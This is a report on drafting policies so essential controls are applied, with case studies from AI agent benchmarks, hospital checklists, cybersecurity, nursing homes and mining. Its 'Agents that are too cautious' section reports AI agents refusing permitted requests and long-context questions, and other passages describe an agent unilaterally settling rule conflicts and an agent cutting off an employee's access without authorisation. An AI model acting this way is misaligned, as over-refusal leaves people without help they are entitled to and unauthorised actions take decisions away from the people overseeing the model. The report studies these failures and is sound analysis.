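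One remedy is to have a separate AI model check the agent's work as it goes along. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested this in *POLICYGUARD* on 50 simulated requests to an airline's customer service. Before the agent changes a booking or issues a payment, the checker reads the policy and the whole conversation, then either allows the action or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. They compared it with ToolGuard, an existing system that uses fixed code and looks only at the details of the proposed action. The table shows the share of requests the agent handled correctly in all four attempts.

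| Agent | No checker | PolicyGuard | ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 44% |

PolicyGuard intervenes only when the agent is about to change something, which is too late if the agent has already skipped an earlier step. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a second system from the same researchers, addresses this. It first turns each policy into a chart of steps. Then, each time the customer writes, its checker finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and tells the agent what to do next. Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, the average share of requests that GPT-5.4 handled correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%.

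Most of the gain came from telecom, where the score rose from 19% to 61%. The telecom policy contains many procedures the agent must follow in order, such as diagnosing a fault before telling the customer how to fix it. In retail, where order rarely matters, the score barely changed.

The chart helped much less without the separate checker. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 25% with the ordinary policy, 32.5% with the chart added to its instructions, and 67.5% when the checker used the chart to guide the agent. On a similar set of retail tasks, giving the agent the chart without the checker lowered its score from 57.5% to 35%. Rewriting a policy as a neat series of steps therefore does not guarantee that an agent will follow it better.

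Kang and colleagues used models older than the current leaders on the handbook test, so the gains may be smaller today. A checker is also an AI model and can make mistakes. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important controls in software outside the model.

### Agents that are too cautious

ToolGuard lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score because it blocked too many permitted requests. With ToolGuard, the agent refused all 24 forbidden requests in every attempt, compared with 23 without it. But it completed only five of the 26 permitted requests in all four attempts, down from 13. A manager who counted only violations would see an improvement and miss that more customers with legitimate requests went without help.

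In Arize's test, Claude Opus 4.7 also refused more often as the list of required words grew. Arize thinks a safety filter was reacting to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", which are more likely to appear in a longer list. Arize removed the words that looked dangerous but still had to retry many times. GPT-5.5 sometimes refused too, on the grounds that it couldn't fit 4,000 exact terms into a coherent report. Arize counted these refusals as failures, although the objection was reasonable given the task.

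Eliav found a similar pattern with long documents. The models read an invented encyclopedia and then answered questions that contained a false statement, such as the wrong width for a star. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused when the text was about 2,000 tokens, but refused 90% of the time at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000. The models seldom agreed with the false statements. When a question asked for a fact that the text didn't contain, they never made one up, though a model that refuses most questions will also avoid inventing facts.

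This kind of refusal causes some of the same problems as over-compliance by people. If an agent with a very long policy declines to say whether a scan needs review, it hasn't broken a rule about accuracy, but someone else has to do the work. A company that sets a strict filter mainly to avoid blame could be acting defensively, but the agent isn't, because it has no job to lose.

### Does volume still matter if the agent reads everything?

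An agent can read a 100-page policy before each task and, unlike staff, it doesn't run out of patience. Some evidence also suggests that extra text does little harm by itself. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which an agent wrote software. McMillan measured how often the agent followed one simple rule in its instruction file, which was to start every function (a self-contained piece of code) with a particular comment. Lengthening the file from 25 lines to 500 had no detectable effect on compliance.

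Repetition mattered more. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it would include the comment fell by about 5.6% on average, although much of the decline came in the first three or four functions. At the hospital, an agent might follow the 24-hour clause despite the 59 others, but it could become less reliable as it worked through 150 scans. This is only a guess, because a comment in code is much simpler than the clause.

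Extra text that doesn't affect the task therefore seems to be less of a problem for agents than for people. A long rulebook still causes problems when many of its rules apply at once or depend on each other, as results from Eliav and from Yuan and colleagues show. Some problems remain even if the agent reads and remembers the whole rulebook.

If two rules conflict, the agent can't follow both. In some of McMillan's sessions, a second file contained a rule against putting that kind of comment inside a function. The second rule had no detectable effect on how often the agent added the comment, so each time the agent followed the first rule, it broke the second. A compliance check that covered only the first rule would have missed these violations. The agent in effect decided which rule would prevail, a decision that belongs to whoever wrote the rules.

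An agent also can't apply a rule without the necessary facts. If the hospital's logs omit the label that the software gave each scan, the agent can't work out which scans to send for review, however carefully it reads the rules. The tests largely exclude this problem. Yuan and colleagues had people confirm that the files for every problem contained enough information to solve it, and Panavas and colleagues revised any criterion that a correct reading of the handbook couldn't satisfy. Real organisations don't check their policies this way before giving them to an agent, so agents may do worse at work than in the tests.

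Finally, a list of rules may not show which ones matter most. Suppose the hospital's agent has time either to find a radiologist for the unread scans or to finish the quarterly AI report before its deadline. The policy requires both but doesn't rank them. The agent might guess correctly, since the danger to patients is fairly obvious, but an email from a manager who wants the report might also sway it. HANDBOOK.md scores don't show how often agents would choose wrongly, because an attempt fails whether the agent misses an essential control or a minor formality.

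## Do short lists of essential controls work better?

Short lists have worked very well in some places and made no clear difference in others. Catheter infections fell by about two-thirds after intensive care units in Michigan adopted five practices, but deaths and complications barely changed when hospitals in Ontario adopted a surgical checklist. Short lists in cybersecurity and nursing home regulation have had encouraging results, although these are weaker evidence that safety improved.

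### Five practices against infection

A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in or near the heart, and it can let bacteria into the blood. In American intensive care units, these catheters may have caused 80,000 bloodstream infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, describe an attempt to reduce the number in Michigan. They chose five practices from federal recommendations, looking for the largest effect on infections and the fewest obstacles to use. Clinicians had to:

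- wash their hands
- use full sterile barriers, such as gowns and drapes
- clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine
- avoid inserting the catheter at the groin if possible
- remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

Sixteen to 18 months after the units adopted the practices, the average rate had fallen from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4. (A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.) The estimated fall was 66% in a statistical model that adjusted for hospital size and type. The data came from 103 units, which had 85% of Michigan's intensive care beds.

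The drop in the median rate from 2.7 to zero overstates the improvement. A typical unit had only about 500 catheter-days in three months. At the new average rate, the expected number of infections in that time was 0.7, so the unit had about an even chance of recording none.

The researchers couldn't randomly assign units to a control group because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Also, 48 of the 103 units supplied no data from before they started, but the fall was even larger, at 85%, among the 53 units with continuous data. According to *Explaining Matching Michigan*, later research with comparison groups suggests that the effect was probably real. In one randomised trial outside Michigan, infections fell faster than the general trend at hospitals using the programme.

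### What came with the list

Michigan's units did much more than adopt a checklist, though people sometimes credit the checklist alone for their success. Each unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders, who received coaching and joined a conference call every other week. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* adds that each team also had a senior manager and an infection-control specialist. Staff kept the supplies together on a cart and discussed on daily rounds which catheters could be removed. If a clinician skipped one of the practices, someone stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. The teams received a monthly count of their patients' infections.

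The researchers also asked hospital chief executives to stock chlorhexidine, a disinfectant. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the request, 43 kept it on their catheter carts. Without it, staff couldn't have followed the rule however short the list was, just as the energy company's employees couldn't use encrypted drives that were too small for their files.

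Pronovost and colleagues didn't watch clinicians insert catheters, so they don't know how often staff followed each practice. They also couldn't separate the effect of the five practices from the effects of the team leaders, the monthly figures or a wider safety programme that the units ran at the same time. Their results support the package as a whole, but they don't show that five rules work better than fifty, because no unit tried fifty.

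### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting sponges. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) collected data before and after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals, each in a different city, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half, and thousands of hospitals around the world took up the checklist.

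From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each of 101 hospitals introduced a checklist with three months afterwards. These hospitals performed almost all the surgery in the province.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
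|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. This rules out an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but a smaller benefit is still possible. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, Ontario had about 60 fewer deaths in those three months.

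Differences in patients' risk explain little of why deaths fell less in Ontario than in the eight hospitals. Ontario's patients did face less risk to begin with, partly because 61% of them had day surgery, so the checklist may have had less to prevent. But among those who stayed in hospital, the death rate started at 1.71%, slightly above the rate in the eight hospitals, and fell only to 1.58%.

### Did Ontario's surgical teams use it?

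Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health disputed those figures in an editorial published with the study, and The Hospitalist summarised his objection in the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

Some evidence supports his view. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as the figures from the eight hospitals imply, and Ontario's teams also completed it in only 39% of operations, deaths there would have fallen by about 18%. That is just within the range the Ontario data allow. If the teams had completed it in 98% of operations, deaths would have fallen by about 46%, which the data rule out.

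In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell sharply for patients whose checklist was complete, but not for the others. This difference may overstate the checklist's effect, because staff could have been more likely to leave it unfinished when a patient was very ill. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference.

They also suggest that the earlier studies may have exaggerated the benefit. Staff in the eight hospitals knew researchers were studying them and may have taken more care for that reason, and there was no comparison group. Studies with good results are also more likely to get published. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, found mixed results even where hospitals trained their staff. One American study combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections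 after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the death rate didn't improve.

Nobody can settle the dispute from the Ontario data, because the researchers had only the hospitals' own reports of what happened in the operating theatre. Either way, the province could learn very little about patients' safety from a completion rate close to 100%. The length of either list may matter less than the fact that Ontario's hospitals had to report how often they completed a form, while Michigan's teams received figures on the infections they were trying to prevent.

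### Five controls against cyber-attacks

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for having five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. At the higher level, called Plus, independent testers also examine its systems.

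A short list of controls could plausibly work because attackers tend to reuse a few methods. Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*, reports from official data that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (DSIT, 2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department, describes two technical tests by Such and colleagues. In the first, from 2015, the five Cyber Essentials controls dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In the second, from 2019, which covered 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls dealt fully with 69% of 137 weaknesses and partly with another 29%. The tests show how well the controls work once in place, but not whether certification leads more firms to use them.

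For the evaluation, consultants surveyed 606 organisations that were or had been certified and 516 that never had been. They relied largely on opinion and didn't try to count the attacks that the scheme had prevented, because attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not want to disclose them. For example, 82% of the scheme's users were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own understanding of cybersecurity, so confidence is weak evidence of safety.

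The survey also suggests that following a longer standard doesn't guarantee that an organisation has the basic controls in place. It included 53 organisations that were certified under ISO 27001, a much broader international security standard, but not under Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls.

### Are certified firms safer, or just more careful?

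*Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a government figure that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Certification may not account for all of this difference, because organisations choose whether to get certified and careful ones may be more likely to do so.

Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year. If every certified firm is careful, but only one in ten uncertified firms is, then 1% of certified firms and 9.1% of uncertified firms will make a claim. Certified firms would be 89% less likely to claim even if the certificate had changed nothing. The controls themselves might still work very well, since they may be what makes the careful firms safe.

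DSIT's evaluation doesn't solve the selection problem. The consultants couldn't check in detail how similar the two groups were, and users thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. But 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Selection may be a smaller problem for these firms, though winning a government contract is also a sign of being well organised.

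A better test is now possible. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized firms in November, free certification for some suppliers, and free advisers for selected firms. If the government chose the firms that get advisers at random from the eligible applicants and tracked all applicants' insurance claims, any large difference in claims between the two groups would probably be due to the advisers' help.

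A short list also doesn't help firms that never use it. Muncaster reports 46,245 basic certificates in the year to June 2026, in a country with about 5.7 million small and medium-sized firms. Fewer than 1% of these firms are therefore certified, although others may apply the controls without a certificate.

### Why inspectors agreed on vague standards

Australia's list of nursing home standards was both short and vague. After a series of scandals, the country introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, such as one requiring a "homelike environment". American inspectors at one point had to check more than 500 federal rules, and in most states the total including state rules was more than a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit in *The Politics of Legalism* that the Australian standards at first embarrassed them, because they assumed that inspectors could never apply such loose wording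 consistently.

To test this, an experienced nurse accompanied the official inspectors to 50 homes and rated each home without discussing the standards with them. The total scores matched closely, with a reliability coefficient of 0.93 out of a possible 1. The nurse and the inspectors gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they compared notes.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite contrast this with several American studies. In 20 Wisconsin homes, state and federal teams found 437 breaches between them but agreed on only 8%. In Tennessee, a second team visited 21 homes a day after the first and repeated only 25% of the first team's findings. Agreement was much higher, at 58%, in a study where both teams visited at the same time, as in Australia.

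The American percentages measure agreement on the breaches that either team reported, while the Australian 88% measures agreement on all ratings, so the two aren't directly comparable. If two teams each checked a home against 1,000 rules and reported 20 breaches, with five in common, they would agree on only 14% of the reported breaches but on 97% of all their ratings, because both would have passed the home on nearly everything. However, Australian raters were no more likely to agree that a home had passed a standard than that it had failed, so the difference is probably real, though smaller than it looks.

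One reason is that inspectors don't have time to check every rule in a long list. An Australian team of two or three people spent an average of 6.5 hours in a home, or roughly half an hour of one inspector's time per standard. At that rate, checking 1,000 rules would take one inspector over 500 hours. American inspectors coped by using the rules they remembered. One said they used about 10% of the rules repeatedly and never used most of them. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because its food problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. A dietician who came two weeks later failed the home on many of the same rules.

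With so many rules, inspectors often decided first that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to record it under. Two teams could therefore report the same problem differently, so the extra rules increased the discretion they were meant to limit. The Australian teams could discuss the evidence for every standard, and then had to explain each rating to the home's managers.

The detailed American procedures also encouraged superficial compliance. If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, staff could wheel in residents who were asleep. Australian inspectors were freer to ask residents whether they enjoyed the activities.

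The two systems also differed in ways other than length. Governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups negotiated Australia's standards, and 93% of nursing directors had taken a course on them. Australian inspectors also relied more on what residents told them. The consistency may not have extended across the country, because the nurses and the official teams they accompanied worked in the same state.

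Inspectors can also agree with each other while residents receive poor care. *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* (Sheehy, 2019) reports that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by Bupa, a British healthcare company, failed health and safety standards. The consistency of inspections three decades earlier is therefore not proof of good care, although these figures don't show that broad standards caused the failures.

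### The case for precise rules

A vague standard is easier to apply when people already know what good practice looks like. Nursing directors and inspectors who are trained nurses have that knowledge, but the owner of a small café may not know which bacteria grow in cooked rice. Fairman and Yapp's 2005 research on British food businesses is the best-known basis for the view that small firms without experts often want to be told exactly what to do.

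In related work for the UK's Food Standards Agency, Yapp and Fairman describe two kinds of food safety regulation. Prescriptive rules set out what a business must have, such as hand washbasins. Under hazard analysis, the business has to work out what could go wrong in its own kitchen, write rules to prevent it and follow them. This lets a large manufacturer fit its controls to its production line, but it means a café owner has to do the work of a food scientist.

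Small organisations that use AI face a similar problem. A clinic with two doctors may not know what "effective human oversight" of its scan-ranking software involves, but it can follow an instruction as specific as the imaginary hospital's 24-hour clause. This is consistent with the finding that small banks are more sensitive to the number of concepts in a regulation.

A list can be precise without being long. Michigan's list told clinicians which disinfectant to use. Cyber Essentials also suits small firms in this respect, because it names the controls and outside assessors can answer questions. But precision makes a list less flexible. A rule that names one disinfectant works only while that disinfectant remains a good choice. AI products change much faster than disinfectants, so precise rules about them would probably need updating more often.

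Regulators don't have to choose between precise rules and broad goals for everyone. A UK government review found that pure versions of either approach are rare. For example, regulators may set a broad goal and promise that anyone who follows a particular procedure will count as having met it. The review also found little systematic research comparing the two approaches, so the case for precise rules rests more on a plausible account of what small firms need than on evidence that such rules make them safer.

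### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Staff in Michigan could see which patients had a catheter, so they knew when the list applied. With AI, deciding whether a list applies is often the hardest part, and some US federal agencies failed to complete a list of seven practices even for just one or two systems. The revised US bank guidance is also shorter and focuses on the most damaging models, but it is too recent for anyone to know whether risks have fallen. Even when everyone agrees that a list applies, several things that helped in Michigan may be harder to arrange for AI.

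Researchers already knew much about how catheters cause infections, so they could choose practices that target the causes. For a narrow AI system in a familiar setting, a deployer can sometimes do something similar. The imaginary hospital's review of non-urgent scans can catch a missed brain bleed whatever caused the mistake, so the hospital doesn't need to understand the model. An agent that can send emails, change records and make payments could do harm in many more ways, so a list of controls based on past incidents may miss the next one. A provider's update can also introduce new faults overnight.

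Staff support may be hard to keep, even if staff accept the list at first. In Michigan, the units volunteered, and the practices mostly added a little work to a procedure clinicians already did. At the hospital, the 24-hour clause adds 150 reviews a day. If one non-urgent scan in 2,000 shows a serious bleed, a radiologist who reviews 50 per shift will find one about every 40 shifts. After a month of finding nothing, even a conscientious radiologist may start to glance at the scans instead of reading them. Telling the whole department about each bleed a review catches could help, much as monthly infection figures may have helped in Michigan.

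Those infection figures depended on a national definition and on specialists who were independent of the staff they monitored. Pronovost and colleagues note that most other areas of patient safety had nothing similar. The hospital could count the bleeds its software missed, and at a rate of one in 2,000 it would expect about 27 a year. But it would find many of them only by reviewing scans, so a department that stopped the reviews would also appear to have fewer misses. Employers have a harder task because they rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. They can compare how often a tool selects men and women, as New York's audits do, but this won't show whether the tool rejects good applicants of both sexes.

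Finally, someone in Michigan could halt a procedure on the spot. Few deployers seem to have an equivalent, judging by the IAPP consultant who often got no answer when he asked at what point they would suspend a system. Stopping AI can also create risks. If the hospital switches off its ranking software, radiologists have to read scans in some other order, and a patient with a stroke may wait longer unless the hospital has planned for this. An agent may cut off an employee's access without authorisation and send the announcement to everyone before a manager notices, so software has to block these actions until the right person approves them.

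## How should requirements be written so that the essential controls are applied?

A drafter can start from the harm, choose the few controls that stop it, and write each one as a specific rule with an owner, a deadline and a check. Mining companies have worked roughly this way for about ten years, and the imaginary hospital could well use their method to sort its 60 clauses. The method doesn't guarantee that people will apply the controls. In most of the fatal mining incidents that the industry reviewed for 2025, the main problem was that a control was poorly executed.

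### How mining companies choose their controls

The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry body, describes the method in its *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2015). A company first lists the events that could do the most damage, such as an underground fire. ICMM recommends choosing them by their worst foreseeable consequences, because people can easily misjudge how likely a rare disaster is. The company then draws a "bowtie" diagram for each event, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and, in between, the controls that could block each path.

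A control must be a human act, an object or a combination of the two. It must prevent or limit the event, and people must be able to specify, measure and audit its performance. Plans, procedures, rules and training don't qualify, although they may support a control. ICMM warns that counting them as controls clutters diagrams and draws attention away from the controls that directly stop the event.

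A control is critical if its failure would significantly increase the risk despite the other controls, which is close to this report's definition of an essential control. Each critical control needs a performance standard, regular checks and a point at which the company must act. In ICMM's worked example, an enclosed cab protects the driver of a mining vehicle from diesel particles. The cab's air pressure must be high enough to keep particles out, and its filter must be more than 99% efficient. Staff inspect the filter every 500 hours and replace it every 1,000. If 5% of inspections and tests find ventilation problems that staff don't fix before the truck returns to work, the company must shut down the operation, review the control or investigate.

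Three people share responsibility for the cab. A maintenance supervisor checks the records, a superintendent reviews those checks every week, and the mine manager reads a monthly report and decides what to do.

### Has the method prevented deaths?

ICMM's 26 member companies had their lowest injury rate on record in 2025, but 39 workers died, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM highlights the need to strengthen critical controls* (2026). Deaths have generally risen since 2021. These figures don't show that the method fails, because there is no comparison with similar mines that don't use it.

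ICMM assessed 26 fatal incidents from that year. In 19 of them, the main failure was poor execution of a control. In five it was poor design, and in two it was a missing or unidentified control. Choosing the right controls therefore seems easier than making them work every day.

Selleck and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the Reliability of Critical Controls in Construction Projects*, collected 186 reports of serious and fatal incidents at four construction companies. They calculated reliability as

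reliability = share of times the control was in place × share of those times it worked

On average, companies had put the critical controls in place 57% of the time, and the controls worked 41% of the time when in place. That gives a reliability of 23%, although the paper's abstract says 42%. Either figure understates the controls' reliability, because a control that works usually prevents the incident, leaving no report to study.

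The difference between how often controls were implemented and how often they worked is more useful. In lifting operations, companies had implemented controls on workers' competence 82% of the time, but these controls worked only 28% of the time. A hospital could likewise give every reviewer a training certificate and still have reviewers who miss bleeds.

ICMM published a new edition of its guide in April 2026. The new edition has stronger criteria for identifying and verifying critical controls and puts more emphasis on involving frontline staff, according to *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (Nkomfe, 2026).

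### The drafting steps and their support

Critical control management helps an organisation decide which controls to protect, but it gives little help with wording the requirements. The table adds steps that follow from the research in earlier sections.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| Trace the harm and pick the controls | Long use in mining, with an uncertain effect on deaths |
| Base the scope test on effects | Cases from New York and US agencies show the problem; the remedy is reasoning |
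| Give each rule one trigger, action and deadline | Mostly reasoning |
| Cut connections between rules | Restaurant inspections, which show a correlation |
| State what is enough | An economic model, and one experiment on unpredictable standards |
| Put documentation in a separate tier | Reasoning from interviews about limited attention |
| Build controls into software or contracts | Incident reports and tests of AI agents |
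| Try the rule out with staff | Mostly reasoning |
| Set a date for removing the rule | Reasoning, with a precedent in hospital accreditation |

No organisation in these studies tried all nine steps together.

### Tracing the harm at the hospital

The event the hospital most wants to prevent is a patient with an urgent condition waiting too long because the software ranked their scan too low. A short version of the bowtie fits in a table.

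| How it could happen | Control |
|---|---|
| The software misreads a scan | A radiologist reads every scan marked non-urgent |
| A new version of the software makes more mistakes | The hospital tests each version before using it |
| A scan never reaches the software | The scan list treats any scan without a label as urgent |
| A radiologist finds the bleed but the treating doctor doesn't hear of it | The radiologist phones the doctor |

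The hospital could question whether testing new versions is essential, since the review would still catch some of the mistakes they introduce. It keeps the test because a bad update could make the software miss more bleeds than the reviewers can find in time.

The hospital then compares the 60 clauses with this list. Suppose that three clauses each secure one of the four controls, 17 support those controls (the staffing rota, for example), and 40 deal with committees, forms and reports. None covers a scan that never reaches the software. The hospital therefore adds a control for this, and also learns which clauses matter less.

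Tracing how the harm happens also helps show whether the deadline is short enough. If a bleed in the head can become dangerous within a few hours, a hospital that reads every non-urgent scan within 23 hours has followed its rule but may not have protected the patient. The scan list could automatically apply a shorter limit to head scans.

ICMM's guide includes one member company's method for rating controls, under which a control that relies only on people's skill and judgement is inadequate for the most severe events. A procedure can be rated adequate if it has built-in rules, trained staff, verified results and strict management of changes. The radiologists' review needs this kind of support, especially on night shifts, when it is easy to put off.

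### What hospital guidance puts first

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from an accreditor and an industry group, takes a similar approach to monitoring. Under this guidance, hospitals should first consider how close a tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. They should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and use their existing safety teams where possible.

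The more detailed guidance that followed is less selective. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists eight areas in which the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) defined baseline controls, including policy, organisational structure, resources and training. Much of what these areas cover would support a control but would not count as one under ICMM's definition. But CHAI expects each hospital to interpret the playbooks in its own context, so a hospital could add its own ranking of the controls.

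The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) goes further in setting priorities by sorting AI uses into three tiers of risk. The template's appendices name the role responsible for each control in the top two tiers. But the top tier includes everything from sepsis prediction to software that takes notes for doctors. A hospital can use the tiers to see which tools need the most care, but it still has to decide which controls on those tools to prioritise.

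### A scope test based on effects

In the opening example, a manager avoided all 60 clauses by calling the scan-ranking software a scheduling tool. KHI's tiers leave some room for the same relabelling, because they list radiology AI as high risk and patient scheduling as moderate. To limit this, KHI puts borderline uses in the higher tier and moves them down only after a review.

Definitions based on technology have a different weakness. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026) of UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, excludes systems that follow fixed rules without learning or inference, but includes some automated systems if they make decisions or classify data. Staff could argue either way about whether the policy covers a tool that ranks scans by fixed rules, although such a tool could delay the same patients as one that learns.

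The hospital could write its test as: "This policy covers any software whose output can change what care patients get or how soon they get it, even if a person checks the output." Staff can settle most cases by imagining the opposite output. If the software marked urgent scans as non-urgent, some patients would wait longer, so the policy covers it. The clause "even if a person checks the output" closes a loophole in the US federal definition, which can leave out software when a person reviews its output.

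Software stays in scope until the patient safety lead removes it and records the reason. The head of radiology shouldn't make this decision, because radiology would have to do the extra work if the software stayed in scope. KHI also tells hospitals to register AI built into a larger product, such as a sepsis model in the patient records system, since staff may not realise they are using AI.

The obvious objection is that such a broad test will capture harmless tools. Software that sends appointment reminders would be in scope because a wrong date could delay care. How much this matters depends on what follows from being in scope. Including a tool is worthwhile when

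*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the tool could cause serious harm that the policy would prevent, *L* is the cost of that harm and *C* is the cost of including the tool. Suppose *L* is €500,000. If inclusion means spending €2,000 to trace possible harms, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.4%. If inclusion brings in all 60 clauses at a cost of €100,000, *p* has to be above 20%. A hospital with a short list of essential rules can therefore afford a much broader scope test.

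### Three clauses, before and after

By a rough count, UNMC's policy contains 60 duties, much like the invented one. Staff must report unsafe outputs "promptly", and someone must re-evaluate models "periodically", but the policy sets no deadline in hours or days, so a radiologist who read only this policy wouldn't know whether a report was late. One deadline wouldn't suit every tool at a hospital and medical school, and UNMC may have more precise rules elsewhere.

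The table rewrites three of the imaginary hospital's clauses. The original versions of the second and third use similar wording to UNMC's.

| Clause | Wording | Components | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, before | A named radiologist reviews every scan marked non-urgent within 24 hours, in line with the staffing, logging and incident policies. | 4 | 3 |
| Review, after | When the software marks a scan non-urgent, the duty radiologist reads it in full within 24 hours of the scan. | 4 | 1 |
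| Testing, before | The AI lead periodically re-evaluates every AI system and takes appropriate action, in line with the purchasing, risk and change policies. | 4 | 3 |
| Testing, after | When the provider issues a new version, the imaging manager keeps it out of use until it passes the 200-scan test. | 3 | 1 |
| Reporting, before | Staff promptly report unsafe outputs, anomalies and misuse through the appropriate channel, in line with the incident, privacy and conduct policies. | 5 | 3 |
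| Reporting, after | When the duty radiologist finds an urgent condition in a scan marked non-urgent, they phone the treating doctor within 15 minutes. | 4 | 0 |

Each new clause has one trigger, one action and one time limit. Together, the three clauses have 11 components instead of 13 and two connections instead of nine. Connections fell more than components, and they were also more strongly linked to breaches in the restaurant study.

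Deleting a cross-reference doesn't necessarily remove the connection between two policies. If the rota has no radiologist on Sundays, staff will miss the deadline whether or not the clause mentions the staffing policy. The table therefore still includes the connection to the staffing policy in the new version, and the hospital has to fix the rota. The new version does remove the connection to the logging policy, because the scan list now shows the software's label automatically.

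The hospital can still follow the testing clause only if its contract with the provider gives it notice of new versions and lets it delay them. The clause also needs a clear pass mark. Suppose the 200 scans include 50 urgent ones, and a version passes if it labels at most two of them non-urgent. A version that misses 10% of urgent scans would pass about 11% of the time, while one that misses 2% would pass about 92% of the time. The test would therefore catch most versions with serious faults, but not those with small ones.

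The new clauses are also narrower. The old reporting clause covered misuse, for example, but the hospital can handle that through its ordinary incident system, which is the kind of system the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend using for AI incidents. The old testing clause could also have caught a gradual decline in accuracy between versions. The hospital can watch for that by counting the urgent conditions that reviewers find each month.

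### Saying what is enough

The hospital can discourage the head of radiology's defensive second readings by adding a sentence: "One full reading by the duty radiologist meets this rule, without a second reading, a form or a signature." This is a safe harbour, a promise that doing a specified thing counts as compliance. The added sentence would save 150 readings a day. In the economic model of vague standards, greater clarity removed most of the defensive spending.

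The hospital can make this promise only about its own disciplinary action. A court or regulator could still decide that relying on a single reading was careless. The head of radiology might therefore keep the second reading unless the regulator makes a similar promise, as the US bank regulator did over model validation.

Certification may come to offer hospitals limited legal protection. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* suggests that the Joint Commission's voluntary certificate could serve as evidence of responsible practice in litigation, and that hospitals without a comparable framework may face more scrutiny. That gives hospitals a reason to get certified. But the certificate covers how a hospital governs AI and doesn't validate individual tools, so a certified hospital could still use software that misses bleeds.

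A safe harbour is also easy to exploit if it rewards something easy to fake. If opening a file counts as reading it, a tired radiologist can "read" 50 files in ten minutes. The hospital could make the department's protection depend on results, such as whether reviewers find enough of the known bleeds in a hidden test. Individual radiologists would still be protected for honest mistakes, because otherwise they might go back to asking for second readings to protect themselves.

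Another risk is that staff will do only the minimum the policy requires. A radiologist who would once have asked a colleague about a difficult scan might now stop after one reading. The policy should therefore let radiologists ask for a second opinion whenever they are in doubt. The hospital can also raise the minimum if an audit shows that single readers miss too many bleeds.

### A separate place for documentation

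The rewritten policy puts the four essential rules on its first page, followed by the 17 supporting clauses, and moves the documentation rules to an appendix. It links these parts with one sentence, "If staff can't do everything, the essential rules come first." A radiologist who has to choose between reading scans and finishing the quarterly AI report can use that sentence to decide, and so can an AI agent working from the same policy.

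KHI's template also puts details that change often in appendices, so the hospital can replace a contact, for example, without revising the whole policy. The appendices contain contact names, approved tools and scripts for telling patients about AI, and each has a person responsible for updating it.

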